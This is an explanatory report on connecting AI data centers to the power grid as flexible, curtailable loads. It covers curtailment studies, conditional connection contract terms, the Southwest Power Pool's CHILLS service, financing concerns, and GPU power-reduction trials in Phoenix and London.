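A national total is useful only if developers build where the grid has spare capacity. Johnson and colleagues compared two ways of placing the 49 GW of data center demand that EPRI expects to be added between 2024 and 2030. Curtailment stayed below 0.1% of annual energy in every region when they distributed the demand to minimize curtailment, but exceeded that level in six regions when they placed it where developers have announced projects.

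The South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia, fared by far the worst. Announced projects there translate to about 13 GW of new demand, but the ideal placement put less than 4 GW in the region. Without new power plants, its new data centers would lose about 2% of their energy, in more than 550 hours across 88 events. Developers still have good reasons to build there, including fiber networks, land and skilled workers.

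One remedy is to steer data centers elsewhere. The Salata Institute's *Making room for data centers without derailing the energy transition* (2026) summarizes a *Nature Communications* paper that combines flexible operation with better siting. The paper proposes an alternative to the usual sequence, in which a developer picks a site and then waits for the utility to check whether the grid can handle it. The alliance's principles don't address where flexible data centers should be built.

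Location within a region also matters, but the Duke study leaves out the transmission network. A data center can keep its region's demand below the peak and still overload the lines that serve it. Norris and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn that their results "cannot be taken as an accurate estimate of the load that can be added". Marketing has not always included this warning. Emerald AI told its June audience that roughly 100 GW could connect today "without new grid or power plant infra", which the Duke study does not show.

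*Shift or curtail?* (2026), a study of how the value of flexibility varies between grids, raises a further problem with timing. The Duke calculation compares new load with the existing grid, so it does not show when utilities would otherwise have built the capacity that flexibility defers. If a utility already plans to open a gas plant in 2028, a flexible data center that connects in 2027 avoids a year of waiting but may not remove the need for the plant. The Nicholas Institute (2026) has since published a follow-up that adds the economics of planning and running power plants.

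### Six sites in PJM

Measuring how much local lines reduce the headroom requires a model of a real network. Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues (2025) obtained one from an unnamed utility in PJM for *Flexible Data Centers*. They added a 500 MW data center at each of six candidate sites, one at a time, and simulated every hour of a year. They also tested the network under contingencies with the data center running.

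The study has close ties to the alliance. Its authors come from Camus Energy, encoord and Princeton University's ZERO Lab, and Camus and encoord are now launch partners. Google paid for the research and reviewed it before publication, and Sivaram was among the outside contributors. The authors say the conclusions are their own. Camus and encoord sell software for the kind of planning the study recommends, and Camus Energy (2026) has used the main finding in its marketing, telling utilities they can connect data centers "3–5 years sooner".

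Two of the six sites could take the full 500 MW without overloading the network. At the other four, the utility could promise only 154 to 326 MW of firm service until it upgraded the network. The lines could carry the rest in all but 7 to 35 hours of the year. At the best of these four sites, the data center had to cut at most 109 MW, a quarter of its actual peak draw of 435 MW, for no more than four hours at a time. At the worst, it had to cut up to 281 MW, almost two thirds of that peak, and one cut lasted 16 hours.

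This is good evidence that transmission shortages can be brief, and that planning for constant full demand can keep out a customer the network could serve more than 99% of the time. But the evidence comes from six sites in one utility's territory, and Brancucci and colleagues caution that other sites may need more curtailment.

The claim that flexible data centers connect three to five years sooner is less well supported. Based on conversations with utilities and developers, the authors assumed that a data center and its basic connection take two years to build and that major transmission upgrades take five to seven. The gain is the difference between those assumptions. Their simulation shows that a site could run while it waited for upgrades, but it did not measure how long sites wait.

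The study also gives less support to the 100 GW claim than the shared sponsors might suggest. Brancucci and colleagues assumed that PJM has no surplus generation, whereas Norris and colleagues found room for 18 GW there. These positions are compatible because the two groups modeled different customers. Norris and colleagues modeled customers that give up all their grid power at the peak if necessary, but the data centers in the PJM study keep a firm supply of 154 to 326 MW at the four constrained sites, which requires capacity.

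In the study, the data center provides the capacity. At the least constrained of the four sites, the owner would build 202 MW of gas generation and sign contracts for 2,000 MW of solar power, along with some wind power and small customer-owned resources. PJM counts the solar as only 118 MW of dependable capacity because little of it is available when the region is most likely to run short. The data center would have to reduce its draw for about 32 hours a year during regional shortages, in addition to the hours when local lines were full.

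The authors then estimated how much flexibility would reduce the need for new power plants and batteries across PJM. Each gigawatt of ordinary data center demand led to 2.17 GW of new plants and batteries, measured by their maximum output. If the data centers accepted curtailment on 20% of their load, that figure fell by 273 MW, or about 13%. A mostly firm data center would therefore still need about 1.9 GW of new capacity per gigawatt of demand. At 60% curtailment, the reduction was 963 MW, or a little under half.

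### Several data centers at once

A line with room for one flexible data center may not have room for six. In an appendix, Brancucci and colleagues added data centers at all six sites together and raised the size of each to 700 MW. The site with the most curtailment had to cut back for 166 hours a year, compared with 35 in the main study, and its curtailed energy rose more than tenfold. Some of the increase came from the larger size, so the result does not show how much came from adding the sites together. Brancucci and colleagues think six such sites are unlikely to connect in one area at the same time, but clusters of data centers are already normal in northern Virginia.

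Utilities can also get more capacity from their existing lines by adjusting the ratings for actual weather. The usual rating assumes fixed weather conditions, but wind and cold air cool the wire and let it carry more. When Brancucci and colleagues made this adjustment, the worst site needed only three hours of curtailment a year, even at 700 MW. They describe this as a simple test that needs detailed follow-up, but it suggests that some of the local shortage comes from how utilities rate their equipment, and that flexible data centers are not the only way to relieve it.

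A regional estimate that addressed all these objections would need several kinds of analysis. EPRI has outlined a method that starts by calculating the probability of a shortage under many combinations of weather and equipment failure. Engineers would then simulate the network hour by hour, and in shorter steps to catch sudden changes in demand, before checking individual lines for overloads. They would run each stage twice, once with data centers that can reduce their power use and once with data centers that can't. Developers can't do this alone because utilities and grid operators hold the detailed network data.

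## The terms of a conditional grid connection

A conditional connection lets a data center start drawing power before the utility has finished all the upgrades, provided the data center accepts curtailment until then. Engineers call this service non-firm. For example, a utility's lines might be able to serve a new data center in all but 35 hours of the year. The utility can connect it early only if it can be sure that the data center will cut its draw in those hours, so the contract requires the data center to do so.

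### A 300 MW site with 200 MW of firm service

Two lines, each able to carry 500 MW, supply an area where existing demand peaks at 300 MW. A developer asks for another 300 MW for a data center. If one line failed at the peak, the other would have to carry 600 MW, 100 MW over its limit. The utility can therefore promise the site 200 MW in every hour, but it needs a third line before it can promise the rest. Under the usual rules, the developer accepts 200 MW or waits for the third line. With a conditional connection, the site opens at 300 MW, of which 200 MW is firm and 100 MW is conditional until the third line is ready.

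Suppose the limit applies for 60 hours a year, when one of the lines is out of service and local demand is high, and the site has to cut its draw by an average of 70 MW. It loses 60 × 70 = 4,200 MWh. At full power all year it would use 300 × 8,760 = 2,628,000 MWh, so the loss is about 0.16%, the same as shutting the whole site for 14 hours. In return, the conditional 100 MW lets the site use about 872,000 MWh more each year. If the third line takes four years, the site gains roughly 3.5 million MWh by not waiting for it.

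The site's deepest cut comes when existing demand is at its peak of 300 MW and a line is out. The site then has to give up all 100 MW of its conditional demand, so it must always be able to run on 200 MW. That is much easier than the near-total shutdowns that Johnson and colleagues found when they added 100 GW of new load nationally. But the third line solves only a local problem. If the region is also short of generation, the utility may have to make more of the site's demand conditional.

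### What the two sides have to agree on

The contract should state the conditional part as a ceiling on the site's total draw rather than a cut of a fixed size. Suppose the site is drawing 240 MW when it is ordered to curtail. If the contract requires a cut of 100 MW, the site has to drop to 140 MW, even though 200 MW would be low enough for the line. A ceiling of 200 MW would require only the 40 MW cut that the grid needs, and the operator can check compliance at the meter.

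The contract also specifies what triggers curtailment. If the obstacle is a weak line, the trigger can be the flow on that line reaching its limit, or a forecast that it will. For a regional shortage of capacity, it might be a forecast that reserves will fall below a set level. A declared emergency is a broader trigger that covers events nobody listed in advance, and it leaves the most to the operator's judgment. The parties can also use a price. For example, the site might agree to cut back whenever wholesale power costs more than $1,000 per MWh, which both sides can observe and so can't dispute. But a high regional price doesn't always coincide with an overload on a particular line, so a price trigger could leave the two lines in the example unprotected.

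How often the site has to cut its power use depends heavily on how fast it can respond. A power line can usually carry more than its normal limit for some minutes, because the metal takes time to heat up. If the site can shed 100 MW within those minutes, the operator can let it run at full power while both lines work and cut it only after one fails. A site that needs an hour to wind down has to reduce its draw beforehand, in every hour when losing one line would overload the other. In the example, that means every hour when existing demand is above 200 MW. If there are 2,500 such hours, with an average cut of 35 MW, the site loses 87,500 MWh a year, or 3.3% of its possible use. That is about 21 times what the faster site loses.

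How much notice a utility can give before a cut depends on the cause. Utilities schedule most repairs well ahead and can tell the customer which days to expect a cut. Forecasts show heat waves a few days ahead. Nobody can give notice of a line failure, so a contract that promises a day's warning for every cut would be of little use against sudden equipment failures.

An annual limit of 60 hours could mean four hours on each of fifteen summer evenings, which a battery can cover, or 60 hours in a row while a crew replaces a transformer, which a battery probably can't. Developers therefore care about the longest event and the recovery time between events as well as the annual total.

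The terms need to settle who sends the order to cut power use. The grid operator monitors the whole region while the utility monitors its own substations, so a site that takes orders from both may get conflicting ones. In Texas, a load that registers as controllable can take dispatch instructions from the grid operator. Elsewhere, the utility is often the grid operator's customer and the data center is the utility's, so the order passes through two contracts, which need to have the same limits and deadlines. The parties also need to agree on what the site does if communication fails. Dropping to its firm level is the safe choice for the grid.

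Conditional customers normally lose grid power before firm ones, but that rule does not set the order among conditional customers. Suppose a second data center with 100 MW of conditional service opens in the same area, and one day the line is 60 MW over its limit. If the two sites share the cut equally, each loses 30 MW. If the newest site is cut first, it loses all 60 MW and the original site loses nothing. Equal sharing makes the first site's position worse with each new neighbor, while cutting the newest first protects the first site's investors but may leave later applicants with an offer not worth taking. Both rules are harder to apply because sites differ in how much of their power flows through the overloaded line. If a fifth of a site's power flows through that line, the site must cut its draw by 50 MW to reduce the line's load by 10 MW.

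Finally, the contract has to set out how conditional service ends. The 100 MW could become firm on the day the third line enters service, or only after a new study. If several upgrades are under way, the firm amount could rise in steps as the utility finishes each one. The hardest case is a line that the utility finishes years late or never builds, because the developer will already have spent its money on a 300 MW site.

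### How the study changes

An ordinary system impact study lists overloads, and the utility must build an upgrade for each one before the whole site can receive firm service.

If the customer can be curtailed, the utility has less to build before the site opens, but its engineers need to do more calculations. They first lower the site's draw in the model until the overloads disappear, which gives the firm amount. Then they run the model through every hour of a year, and preferably through several years of weather, to find when the remaining 100 MW would overload equipment, by how much and for how long. Brancucci and colleagues did this for one year at their six sites in PJM. The engineers also have to repeat the contingency tests with the site's response included, to confirm that the site would cut its draw soon enough to protect the equipment.

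The results give the developer a forecast of curtailment instead of a list of upgrades that must all be finished before the site can connect. The upgrades are still needed if the developer wants firm service later, but the utility can build them while the site is running.

Suppose a project needs one year of studies and five years of line work, both within the range that American Transmission Company quotes, and the site takes three years to build. The project would open after six years with firm service, but with a conditional connection it can open after three, once the buildings and substation are ready. It saves three years by opening before the line work is finished, not through faster studies. A conditional connection saves no time if the slowest item is the substation or a transformer for the site itself.

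Curtailment also cannot solve every problem that a study finds. A new site may need stronger circuit breakers nearby, and it has to meet the ride-through requirements. Drawing less power on hot afternoons removes neither need, so engineers have to check how a flexible site behaves in the seconds after a fault as carefully as they would for a firm site.

### How it differs from demand response and load shedding

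In public discussion, people often confuse a conditional connection with one of the two ways utilities already reduce demand when supply is short.

| | Demand response | Conditional connection | Emergency load shedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to cut | Connected customers who have signed up | A new customer whose upgrades are unfinished | Potentially any customer, including firm ones |
| What the customer gets | Payment or a lower rate | An earlier or larger connection | Nothing |
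| When it happens | Under the conditions of the program | Under the conditions of the contract | When the operator has no other way to protect the grid |
| How planners treat it | As a resource that helps meet the peak | As demand they need not serve at the peak | As a failure to avoid |

A demand response customer has a right to the power and sells part of it back for a few hours. If the payments stop being worthwhile, the customer can usually leave the program and keep its full connection. A conditional customer has no right to the power in those hours and cannot leave the arrangement until the upgrades are done. The utility can therefore postpone building a line with more confidence than if it relied on a program that customers might leave next year.

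The difference also affects what a site can sell. Suppose a heat wave leaves the region short of capacity and the contract covers regional shortages too. The operator first cuts the conditional 100 MW. Planners had set aside no power plants for that demand, so a capacity payment to the site for this cut would make other customers pay for capacity they already had. But the site could sell a further cut of 50 MW from its firm 200 MW, just as a factory could.

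Emergency load shedding is commonly called a rolling blackout. The operator orders utilities to disconnect customers, and they switch off neighborhoods in turn. Customers don't agree to this in advance, and businesses can't plan around it. Conditional customers make blackouts less likely because the operator can cut them first, but only if they respond. If they don't, the utility may have connected more demand than it can safely serve, and blackouts become more likely than if it had made them wait to connect.

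### The Southwest Power Pool's conditional service

The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the grid operator for the central plains, now has a standard service of this kind, called Conditional High Impact Large Load Service (CHILLS). FERC approved it on June 5, 2026. According to Howland (2026), in *FERC approves SPP non-firm, large-load transmission service*, it is meant to bring data centers and other large loads online quickly, but SPP can cut their service when the grid is strained.

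SPP's staff first proposed the service in June 2025 in a draft tariff, *Integrate & Operate High Impact Large Loads* (2025). They marked it urgent, arguing that the lack of formal procedures was already delaying investment and could lead developers to cancel projects. The board set the package aside at its August meeting and later approved it as one of two measures that RTO Insider's *high-impact large loads (HILLs)* calls contentious. By then SPP had removed conditional service from the package, as Climate Solutions Law reported in September.

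FERC (2026) accepted the rest, a new study process for large loads and the power plants that serve them, effective January 15. SPP's stakeholders then "overwhelmingly endorsed" a separate version of the conditional service, according to RTO Insider, and SPP filed it with FERC on February 10.

The 2025 draft shows how SPP's staff intended the service to work, but SPP changed at least one important term before approval. The draft limited service to five years. The approved limit is seven years, according to *FERC Approves SPP Non-Firm, Large-Load Transmission Service*, a summary by Certrec, which advises power companies on compliance.

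#### Who can apply, and how long the study takes

A customer qualifies with a load of at least 50 MW connected above 69 kilovolts, or at least 10 MW connected at 69 kilovolts or below. The draft gives data centers, cryptocurrency mines, hydrogen plants and arc furnaces as examples. Certrec adds that critical loads cannot use the service. The draft defines conditional load as a portion of a large load, so a site like the one in the example could hold firm service for 200 MW and conditional service for 100 MW.

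The formal applicant is a customer of SPP's transmission network and will often be the local utility. It must supply a ten-year forecast of demand and of the power plants that will meet it. If the lines cannot carry the full amount of conditional service requested, under its draft SPP must offer whatever part fits without new facilities. A developer who asks for 100 MW might therefore get an offer of 60 MW.

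SPP aims to finish its studies in 90 days, compared with the 6 to 18 months that American Transmission Company allows. A 2025 SPP presentation lists what its engineers check in that time. They simulate whether the grid stays stable in the seconds after a fault, and how long a fault can last before power plants fall out of step with one another. They measure the grid's strength at the connection point. They also screen for fast electrical interactions between the site's electronics and the grid, and run a much more detailed simulation if they find a problem.

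Some observers doubted the timetable. Konidena, in *SPP’s Large Load Integration path looks good now!*, withdrew his doubts after speaking with SPP's staff, but he assumed that the customer would supply all its data in advance through its utility. That assumption matters because late data and changes of plan are among the usual causes of delay. The 90-day timetable also covers only the studies. SPP describes the process as being for large loads paired with new or planned generation, so a developer without such generation should be careful about relying on it.

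Before August 2025, SPP couldn't study many requests because the applicant didn't yet have enough generation to cover its ten-year forecast. A provisional process now lets SPP study a new load before the power plants that will supply it have connected. FERC accepted the process for that reason and because it would help customers plan for future demand sooner, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts SPP's Provisional Load Interconnection Process* (2025).

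#### When SPP can cut the customer

Conditional customers use the transmission capacity left over after SPP has served everyone with firm service. They have the same priority as monthly non-firm point-to-point service, which traders and utilities use to move power across the region for a month at a time without guaranteed delivery. Under the draft, they rank even below deliveries to firm customers from power plants that those customers have not formally committed to their own supply.

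A conditional customer can thus use most of the capacity only as long as nobody with a better claim needs it. Under SPP's draft, the grid operator and the transmission owners have no obligation to plan the system with enough capacity for conditional service. As SPP signs up more firm customers, less capacity is left for conditional ones. A site curtailed for 60 hours in its first year could be curtailed for many more by its fifth, even if it has kept to every term of its contract.

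The draft lets SPP curtail the site in an emergency or "other unforeseen condition" that threatens reliability, when a network constraint requires it, or to let a transmission owner repair or change its equipment. Neither SPP nor the transmission owner is liable for the customer's losses from cuts made for repairs and similar work. SPP promises "timely" notice of cuts it can schedule, and notice of other cuts as soon as practical. The draft sets no minimum notice period and no limit on the number or length of cuts.

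The parties must settle the procedures for each site in an operating agreement before service starts. The agreement could include a response time and a communication channel suited to the site's equipment. A customer that does not reduce its load when told to pays a penalty. SPP also limits how quickly large loads may ramp up or down, because an abrupt change can disturb the grid, so a site may have to respond quickly but smoothly.

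Natasha Henderson, who manages the use of SPP's grid, told SPP's own blog that building power plants at the same location as a conditional load makes it less likely that SPP will need to turn the load off. SPP has a faster process for connecting such plants, but Certrec notes that their connection agreements end automatically five years after service begins, two years before the longest conditional term runs out. A site that used both for the longest term would need a more permanent connection for its generator before the end of year five, or it would have less protection from shutoffs in the last two years.

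#### The path to firm service

SPP designed CHILLS as a temporary service that a customer uses while it pursues firm service, as it is supposed to do. SPP's 2025 presentation describes CHILLS as curtailable "with a commitment to firm". The customer can pursue firm service through SPP's ordinary process for new delivery points or through the provisional process for loads that still lack generation. Studies in these processes identify the upgrades, and the provisional process assigns their cost to the customer that needs them, as Troutman Energy Report explains.

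Conditional service becomes firm only if the customer completes one of those two routes before the term ends. Certrec says that customers who don't will lose their eligibility, and the 2025 draft states explicitly that they have no right to renew.

The seven-year limit is longer than any wait on American Transmission Company's timetable, but a major new transmission line can take about ten years. If a data center opened three years into that period, seven years of conditional service would last just until the line was due to be finished. Under the original five-year limit, service would have ended two years before then. SPP's longer limit therefore helps developers with the longest waits, although there would still be a gap if the data center opened earlier or the line took longer.

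Under the draft, a customer can postpone the start of service by up to a year for a fee equal to one month's charge. If another applicant needs the same capacity in the meantime, the first customer has 30 days to agree to start paying for it, or it loses the capacity. Once a year, a customer can also reduce the capacity it reserves for the remaining months. It cannot resell or transfer its service. These rules discourage developers from speculating by collecting cheap rights to the grid, but the ban on transfers could worry a lender that expects to sell a failed project to a new owner.

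#### Why FERC accepted it

FERC can accept a tariff only if its terms are just and reasonable and do not unduly discriminate between customers. In October 2026, FERC rejected PJM's proposal for an interim service because parts of it either appeared to be outside the commission's jurisdiction or had not met that standard, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*.

Several features of SPP's service fit the test. SPP offers it to any large load that meets the size thresholds and must apply curtailment without discrimination. Existing firm customers keep priority over the new loads. The service also extends the reasoning of the 2025 provisional process, in which FERC agreed that SPP could study a load before its power plants were ready. CHILLS allows SPP to serve that load on the condition that it yields to others.

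It is unclear whether developers will find the service attractive enough to use. Before the approval, SPP was promoting its region as an "attractive destination" for large power users who want speed and certainty, but CHILLS offers more speed than certainty. Of the terms that the AI Energy Management Alliance left open, SPP has settled the end date and that there will be a penalty, but it has not set a maximum number of hours of curtailment or guaranteed notice.

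SPP is developing a third option called Price Adaptive Load, in which curtailment would respond to prices, according to Modo Energy's *HILLGA*. This may suit some data centers better.

### The financing objection

Developers borrow much of the cost of a data center against the rent its tenants will pay. Tenants pay for computing capacity that is available nearly all the time, and may be entitled to a discount, or to leave, if it isn't. Developers therefore object that they cannot finance a site if the grid operator can cut its power without limit. A lender may agree that the cuts will probably total 60 hours a year and still refuse the loan, because it has to know whether the developer could keep up the repayments in a year with many more.

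An annual cap on the hours of cuts makes the cost of a bad year much easier to estimate. The table shows several caps for the 300 MW site, assuming that every cut is the full 100 MW except in the expected year. The 180-hour cap matches the one in the California program for interruptible customers mentioned earlier.

| Terms of the contract | Most energy lost in a year | Share of the site's possible use |
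|---|---|---|
| Expected year: 60 hours, average cut of 70 MW | 4,200 MWh | 0.16% |
| Cap of 100 hours | 10,000 MWh | 0.38% |
| Cap of 180 hours | 18,000 MWh | 0.68% |
| No cap | 876,000 MWh | 33% |

Under an uncapped contract, the developer cannot rule out losing the site's conditional 100 MW for a whole year, although nobody expects that to happen. The developer would have to persuade the lender with a forecast that the grid operator does not guarantee.

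Grid operators make the serious objection that a line can stay overloaded after the customer reaches the cap. If an ice storm brings down one of the two lines for three weeks in a cold January, the site could use up its 100 hours in the first five days. The remaining line would still be overloaded, and if the data center could then draw its full 300 MW, the utility would have to find another solution or disconnect another customer. A firm customer who never agreed to these terms could end up bearing the risk that the lender refused.

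One compromise is a soft cap, under which the site would cut its power use without compensation for the first 100 hours and the utility would pay it for each additional hour. This would keep the line protected and give the developer some income in a bad year. Other customers might have to fund those payments, though the cost could be small compared with the revenue from an early connection. The parties could also exempt declared emergencies from the cap, or average it over several years so that one severe winter does not exhaust it. Either change would give the lender less of the certainty it wanted.

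Caps seem most practical where the obstacle is a particular line, because engineers can model its flows hour by hour. A cap of 100 hours would leave a margin above the 7 to 35 hours that Brancucci and colleagues found at the constrained sites in PJM. Regional capacity shortages are harder to put an upper limit on, because they depend on weather and on how many other data centers arrive.

Developers can also keep the conditional share small. If the lender bases the loan on the firm 200 MW and does not count on income from the other 100 MW, even unlimited curtailment of the conditional part would not necessarily stop the project. Tenants could likewise use the conditional capacity for work that can be delayed. This does little for developers whose sites have no firm service, who most need an interim connection. They would probably have to build their own generation or batteries, and the lender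 would then weigh the cost against the benefit of opening early.

The other common proposal is a fixed end date, but developers and grid operators can mean opposite things by it. Under SPP's seven-year limit, the customer loses conditional service if it has not obtained firm service by then. A lender would prefer a date by which the utility must provide firm service or pay compensation. Utilities are reluctant to promise that because permits and late transformers can cause delays they don't control. A contract could split the risk by leaving curtailment uncapped until the line's planned completion date and capping it from then on. The developer would take the risk of bad weather in the early years, and the utility would take some of the risk that the line is finished late.

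## How a data center reduces its draw, and what trials have shown

The 300 MW site described earlier must be able to cut its grid draw to 200 MW whenever one of its two lines is out and local demand is at its peak. Its operator can do less computing for a few hours, shift some of it to another region, or keep computing and make up the difference with batteries or generators.

| Method | Time to take effect | How long it can last | What it costs |
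|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the processors' power limits | Seconds | Hours, if users accept slower work | Slower computing |
| Pause or delay jobs | Seconds to minutes | Hours or days, until deadlines approach | Delay, plus time to save and restart the work |
| Move work to another region | Minutes | As long as the other site has room | Spare processors elsewhere |
| Discharge batteries | Under a second | Usually two to four hours | The batteries, and energy lost in charging |
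| Run on-site generators | Seconds to minutes | As long as fuel and permits allow | Equipment, fuel and air pollution |

### Slowing, pausing and moving the work

AI data centers do most of their computing on graphics processing units (GPUs). An operator can send each GPU a command that sets a maximum power, and the chip then lowers its voltage and clock frequency until it is under the limit. At first, power falls faster than speed. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to

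V² × f

where V is the voltage and f is the frequency. If both fall by 10%, switching power falls to 0.9³, or about 73% of its former level, so the chip gives up 27% of that power for 10% of its speed. The real saving is smaller because some of a chip's power doesn't depend on frequency, and the voltage can't go below a minimum.

In *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025) measured how power limits affect the speed of GPUs rated at about 400 watts. Limits near 400 watts reduced speed only slightly, and lower limits reduced it progressively more. Pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, slowed more at mid-range limits than fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts a finished model to a narrower task.

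Pausing a training job saves more power at once than lowering its power limit. Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state, so an operator can stop a job and resume it later from the last copy. The operator can also restart the job on fewer GPUs to keep it progressing. Both options take longer than changing a power limit, but Colangelo and colleagues treat the lost time as negligible because grid events are rare and training jobs often run for days or weeks.

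Postponed work has to run later. If a site normally keeps its servers 95% busy and postpones half its work for three hours, it builds up a backlog equal to an hour and a half of its normal output. With only 5% of its servers free, it needs about 30 hours to catch up. If the site has to make the same cut the next afternoon, the backlog grows. Paused servers also still draw some power. *Grid Demand Flexibility Assessment of AI Data Centers* (2026) accounts for both effects by combining a schedule of delayed work with limits on server capacity and a model of how a server's power varies with its use.

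An operator with data centers in several regions can send work to one where power is plentiful, if the site there has free processors and a copy of the same model. This works best for short requests from users, which involve little data, and it lets the operator cut power use at the original site without making those users wait for hours. Total demand may hardly change, so the method helps only if the receiving region isn't also short of power.

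### Batteries

*Power-Flexible AI Factories* (Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, 2026) states that batteries typically discharge for two to four hours and become costly when they have to cover longer or repeated events. The 300 MW site would need 400 MWh of storage to replace 100 MW for four hours, and 1,600 MWh to replace it for 16 hours, the length of the longest cut that Brancucci and colleagues found.

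Data centers already have batteries, mostly to bridge the short gap between a power failure and the start of the backup generators. Discharging them to help the grid leaves less energy for an outage, and outages are more likely when the grid is under strain. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) notes that earlier studies of these batteries recognized this constraint. A developer who wants to rely on batteries for curtailment will therefore usually have to buy more of them. NVIDIA is preparing for this with a qualification program, introduced in October, that includes technical requirements for battery storage at AI data centers (Vincent, 2026, *NVIDIA's DSX Ready Brings Power and Cooling Into the AI Factory Blueprint*).

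### Generators and air pollution

Most large data centers have diesel generators for outages, and these could cover a curtailment of any depth for as long as fuel lasted, but air pollution rules limit their use. Federal rules have long classed most backup generators as emergency engines. Because these are supposed to run rarely, they don't need the exhaust controls required on other engines. Owners may run them without a time limit when the utility's power fails, and for up to 100 hours a year for testing and maintenance. They may use up to 50 of those hours for other purposes, but generally not to reduce peak demand or earn money from the grid, apart from a narrow exception for local reliability.

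The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once allowed emergency engines to run for up to 100 hours a year for emergency demand response, but a federal appeals court struck down that permission in 2015. A data center with a conditional connection has agreed in advance to curtail, so an order to do so probably would not count as a power failure. A developer who plans to run diesel engines during curtailment should settle the question with the air regulator first, and may need a permit for non-emergency use. State and local rules can be stricter than federal ones.

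Federal standards allow a large emergency diesel generator to emit about 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons per kilowatt-hour, but limit a large non-emergency generator to about 0.67 grams of nitrogen oxides. The 300 MW site loses 4,200 MWh in a typical year of curtailment. Replacing all of it with power from emergency generators could emit up to 27 tonnes of nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons, compared with about 3 tonnes of nitrogen oxides from non-emergency generators. Either type would also emit roughly 3,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The timing worsens the local effect because nitrogen oxides help form ozone on hot, sunny days, when regional power shortages are also common.

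Gas generators are usually cleaner than diesel and more practical for long events, but they depend on pipelines that can run short of gas in severe cold. Developers may still choose generators because they keep all the computing running.

### Why some computing can wait

Training a model repeats the same calculation over a huge amount of data. Nobody uses the model until training ends, so a three-hour pause in a month-long run delays the result by about three hours. Inference, which means running a finished model to produce answers, is harder to pause. A person who asks a chatbot a question expects a reply within seconds, and a program that calls the model may stop working if the reply is late. If the operator pauses inference, users leave or get an error message.

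But some inference, which operators call batch inference, can wait too. A company that needs a million documents summarized by morning doesn't care which hour the work runs. *Flexible Training Workloads in Large-Scale AI Data Centers for Transient-Stability Support* (2026) cites measurements showing that inference clusters leave much more of their available power unused than training clusters do. A site serving live users may therefore have less power to cut than its nominal size implies, particularly if the grid's peak comes when few people are using the service.

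Researchers have looked for ways to use less power on live requests without delaying them. In *Creating Power Flexibility in Datacenters via Query Routing* (2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Bosch and Cornell propose sending some requests to smaller models during a grid event. *From Tokens to Energy Flexibility* (2026) considers running the same model with less precise numbers, for instance by storing its weights as 8-bit integers instead of 16-bit floating-point numbers. Both methods can save energy but may give some users worse answers.

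Operators can also change the batch size, which is the number of requests a GPU handles together. *Inference as Flexibility* (2026) says that batch size affects power, total output and the time between successive words of an answer, and warns that flexibility from inference "is not free curtailment". In its simulation of a 150 MW data center, changes in batch size help batteries smooth out the power swings that training causes, which is a smaller task than sustaining a large cut in power use for several hours.

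### How the software ranks jobs

Emerald AI's product, Emerald Conductor, sorts computing jobs by how much delay each customer will tolerate, then slows, pauses, caps or moves the jobs that can wait, according to Dina's *The fix for AI's power problem is turning it down* (2026). The software can also coordinate computing with a site's batteries and generators, as SiliconANGLE's *Data center power startup Emerald AI raises $150M at $1.05B valuation* (2026) describes.

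An event begins when the utility sends a power target, a start time, a duration, and how quickly the site must ramp down and back up. The software estimates how much power each possible action would save on each job and how it would affect the job's speed. It chooses a set of actions that should meet the target, sends the commands, measures the result and adjusts.

In the company's first trial, each job belonged to one of four tiers. Flex 0 jobs had to run at full speed. Flex 1, 2 and 3 jobs could lose up to 10%, 25% and 50% of their average output over a period of three to six hours. Because these limits apply to an average, the software could completely stop a Flex 3 job for three hours of a six-hour period, or a Flex 2 job for an hour and a half. A 13-hour event like those in Johnson and colleagues' model would use up both allowances long before it ended, so a cut that is easy to deliver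 for three hours may be impossible to sustain for the whole event.

The software can distribute the slowdown in two ways. A "greedy" policy cuts the most flexible jobs first to disturb as few jobs as possible, while a "fair" policy slows many jobs a little. In the trial, pausing jobs under the greedy policy affected the fewest jobs, and limiting power under the fair policy gave the best average speed.

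### The Phoenix test

Colangelo and colleagues ran this trial in 2025 on 256 NVIDIA A100 GPUs in an Oracle data center in Phoenix, Arizona. Ten of the paper's fifteen authors worked for Emerald AI, and the others came from NVIDIA, EPRI and the local utility, Salt River Project. The trial was the first phase of an EPRI program with ten demonstration sites, according to Latitude Media. *Nature Energy* later published the results.

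The utilities set the targets. The cluster had to cut its power by 25% from its average level and hold the cut for three hours as demand approached its daily peak, on May 1 for Arizona Public Service's system and on May 3 for Salt River Project's. It had 15 minutes to ramp down and 15 to ramp up, and it could not exceed its earlier level afterward. Without that limit, many data centers might resume their delayed work together and create a new peak.

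The cluster met the targets on both days. On May 1 the software paused some jobs and changed how many GPUs jobs used, without lowering any power limits. On May 3 it combined power limits with pauses. The researchers also imitated a 2020 emergency in California by cutting power 15% and then a further 10%. In all, they ran 33 experiments of three to six hours with 212 jobs, and every job stayed within the slowdown its tier allowed.

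This is good evidence that software can hold a group of GPUs to a power target while protecting selected jobs. But the researchers chose the jobs and their tiers, in consultation with industry partners, and this largely determined how much flexibility was available. They tested four mixes of work on the cluster's 32 servers. Flex 0 inference, which the software could not adjust, ran on 14 servers in one mix, four in another, and none in a third. The trial did not measure how many paying customers would accept a slowdown, or what discount they would want.

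The researchers also examined each job's behavior before the experiments, so the software could estimate how much power each action would save. The 25% reduction was measured at the GPUs, but a utility meter at the site would also record the power used by cooling, networking, storage and ordinary processors. If GPUs account for 70% of a site's draw and the rest doesn't change, a 25% cut in GPU power would reduce the site's draw by only 17.5%.

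At their rated power, 256 of these GPUs would draw about 100 kilowatts. Emerald AI's June 2026 presentation gives the Phoenix reduction as 40%, but the paper reports 25% for the two utility events, which is the better-documented figure.

### The London test

In December 2025, Emerald AI, National Grid, EPRI, NVIDIA and the cloud company Nebius ran a harder test in London on a smaller cluster, which had 96 of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell Ultra GPUs and drew 130 kilowatts. Over five days, National Grid and EPRI sent 22 dispatch events through an online portal, some without warning.

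The software didn't have the job schedule in advance. A scheduler picked jobs at random and started a new one whenever GPUs became free, so power use rose and fell even without a grid event. During the trial, the software learned how each kind of job responded. Technicians also checked the GPU readings against meters on the equipment racks. These changes address two of the doubts about Phoenix, although the rack meters still don't measure the power used to cool the building.

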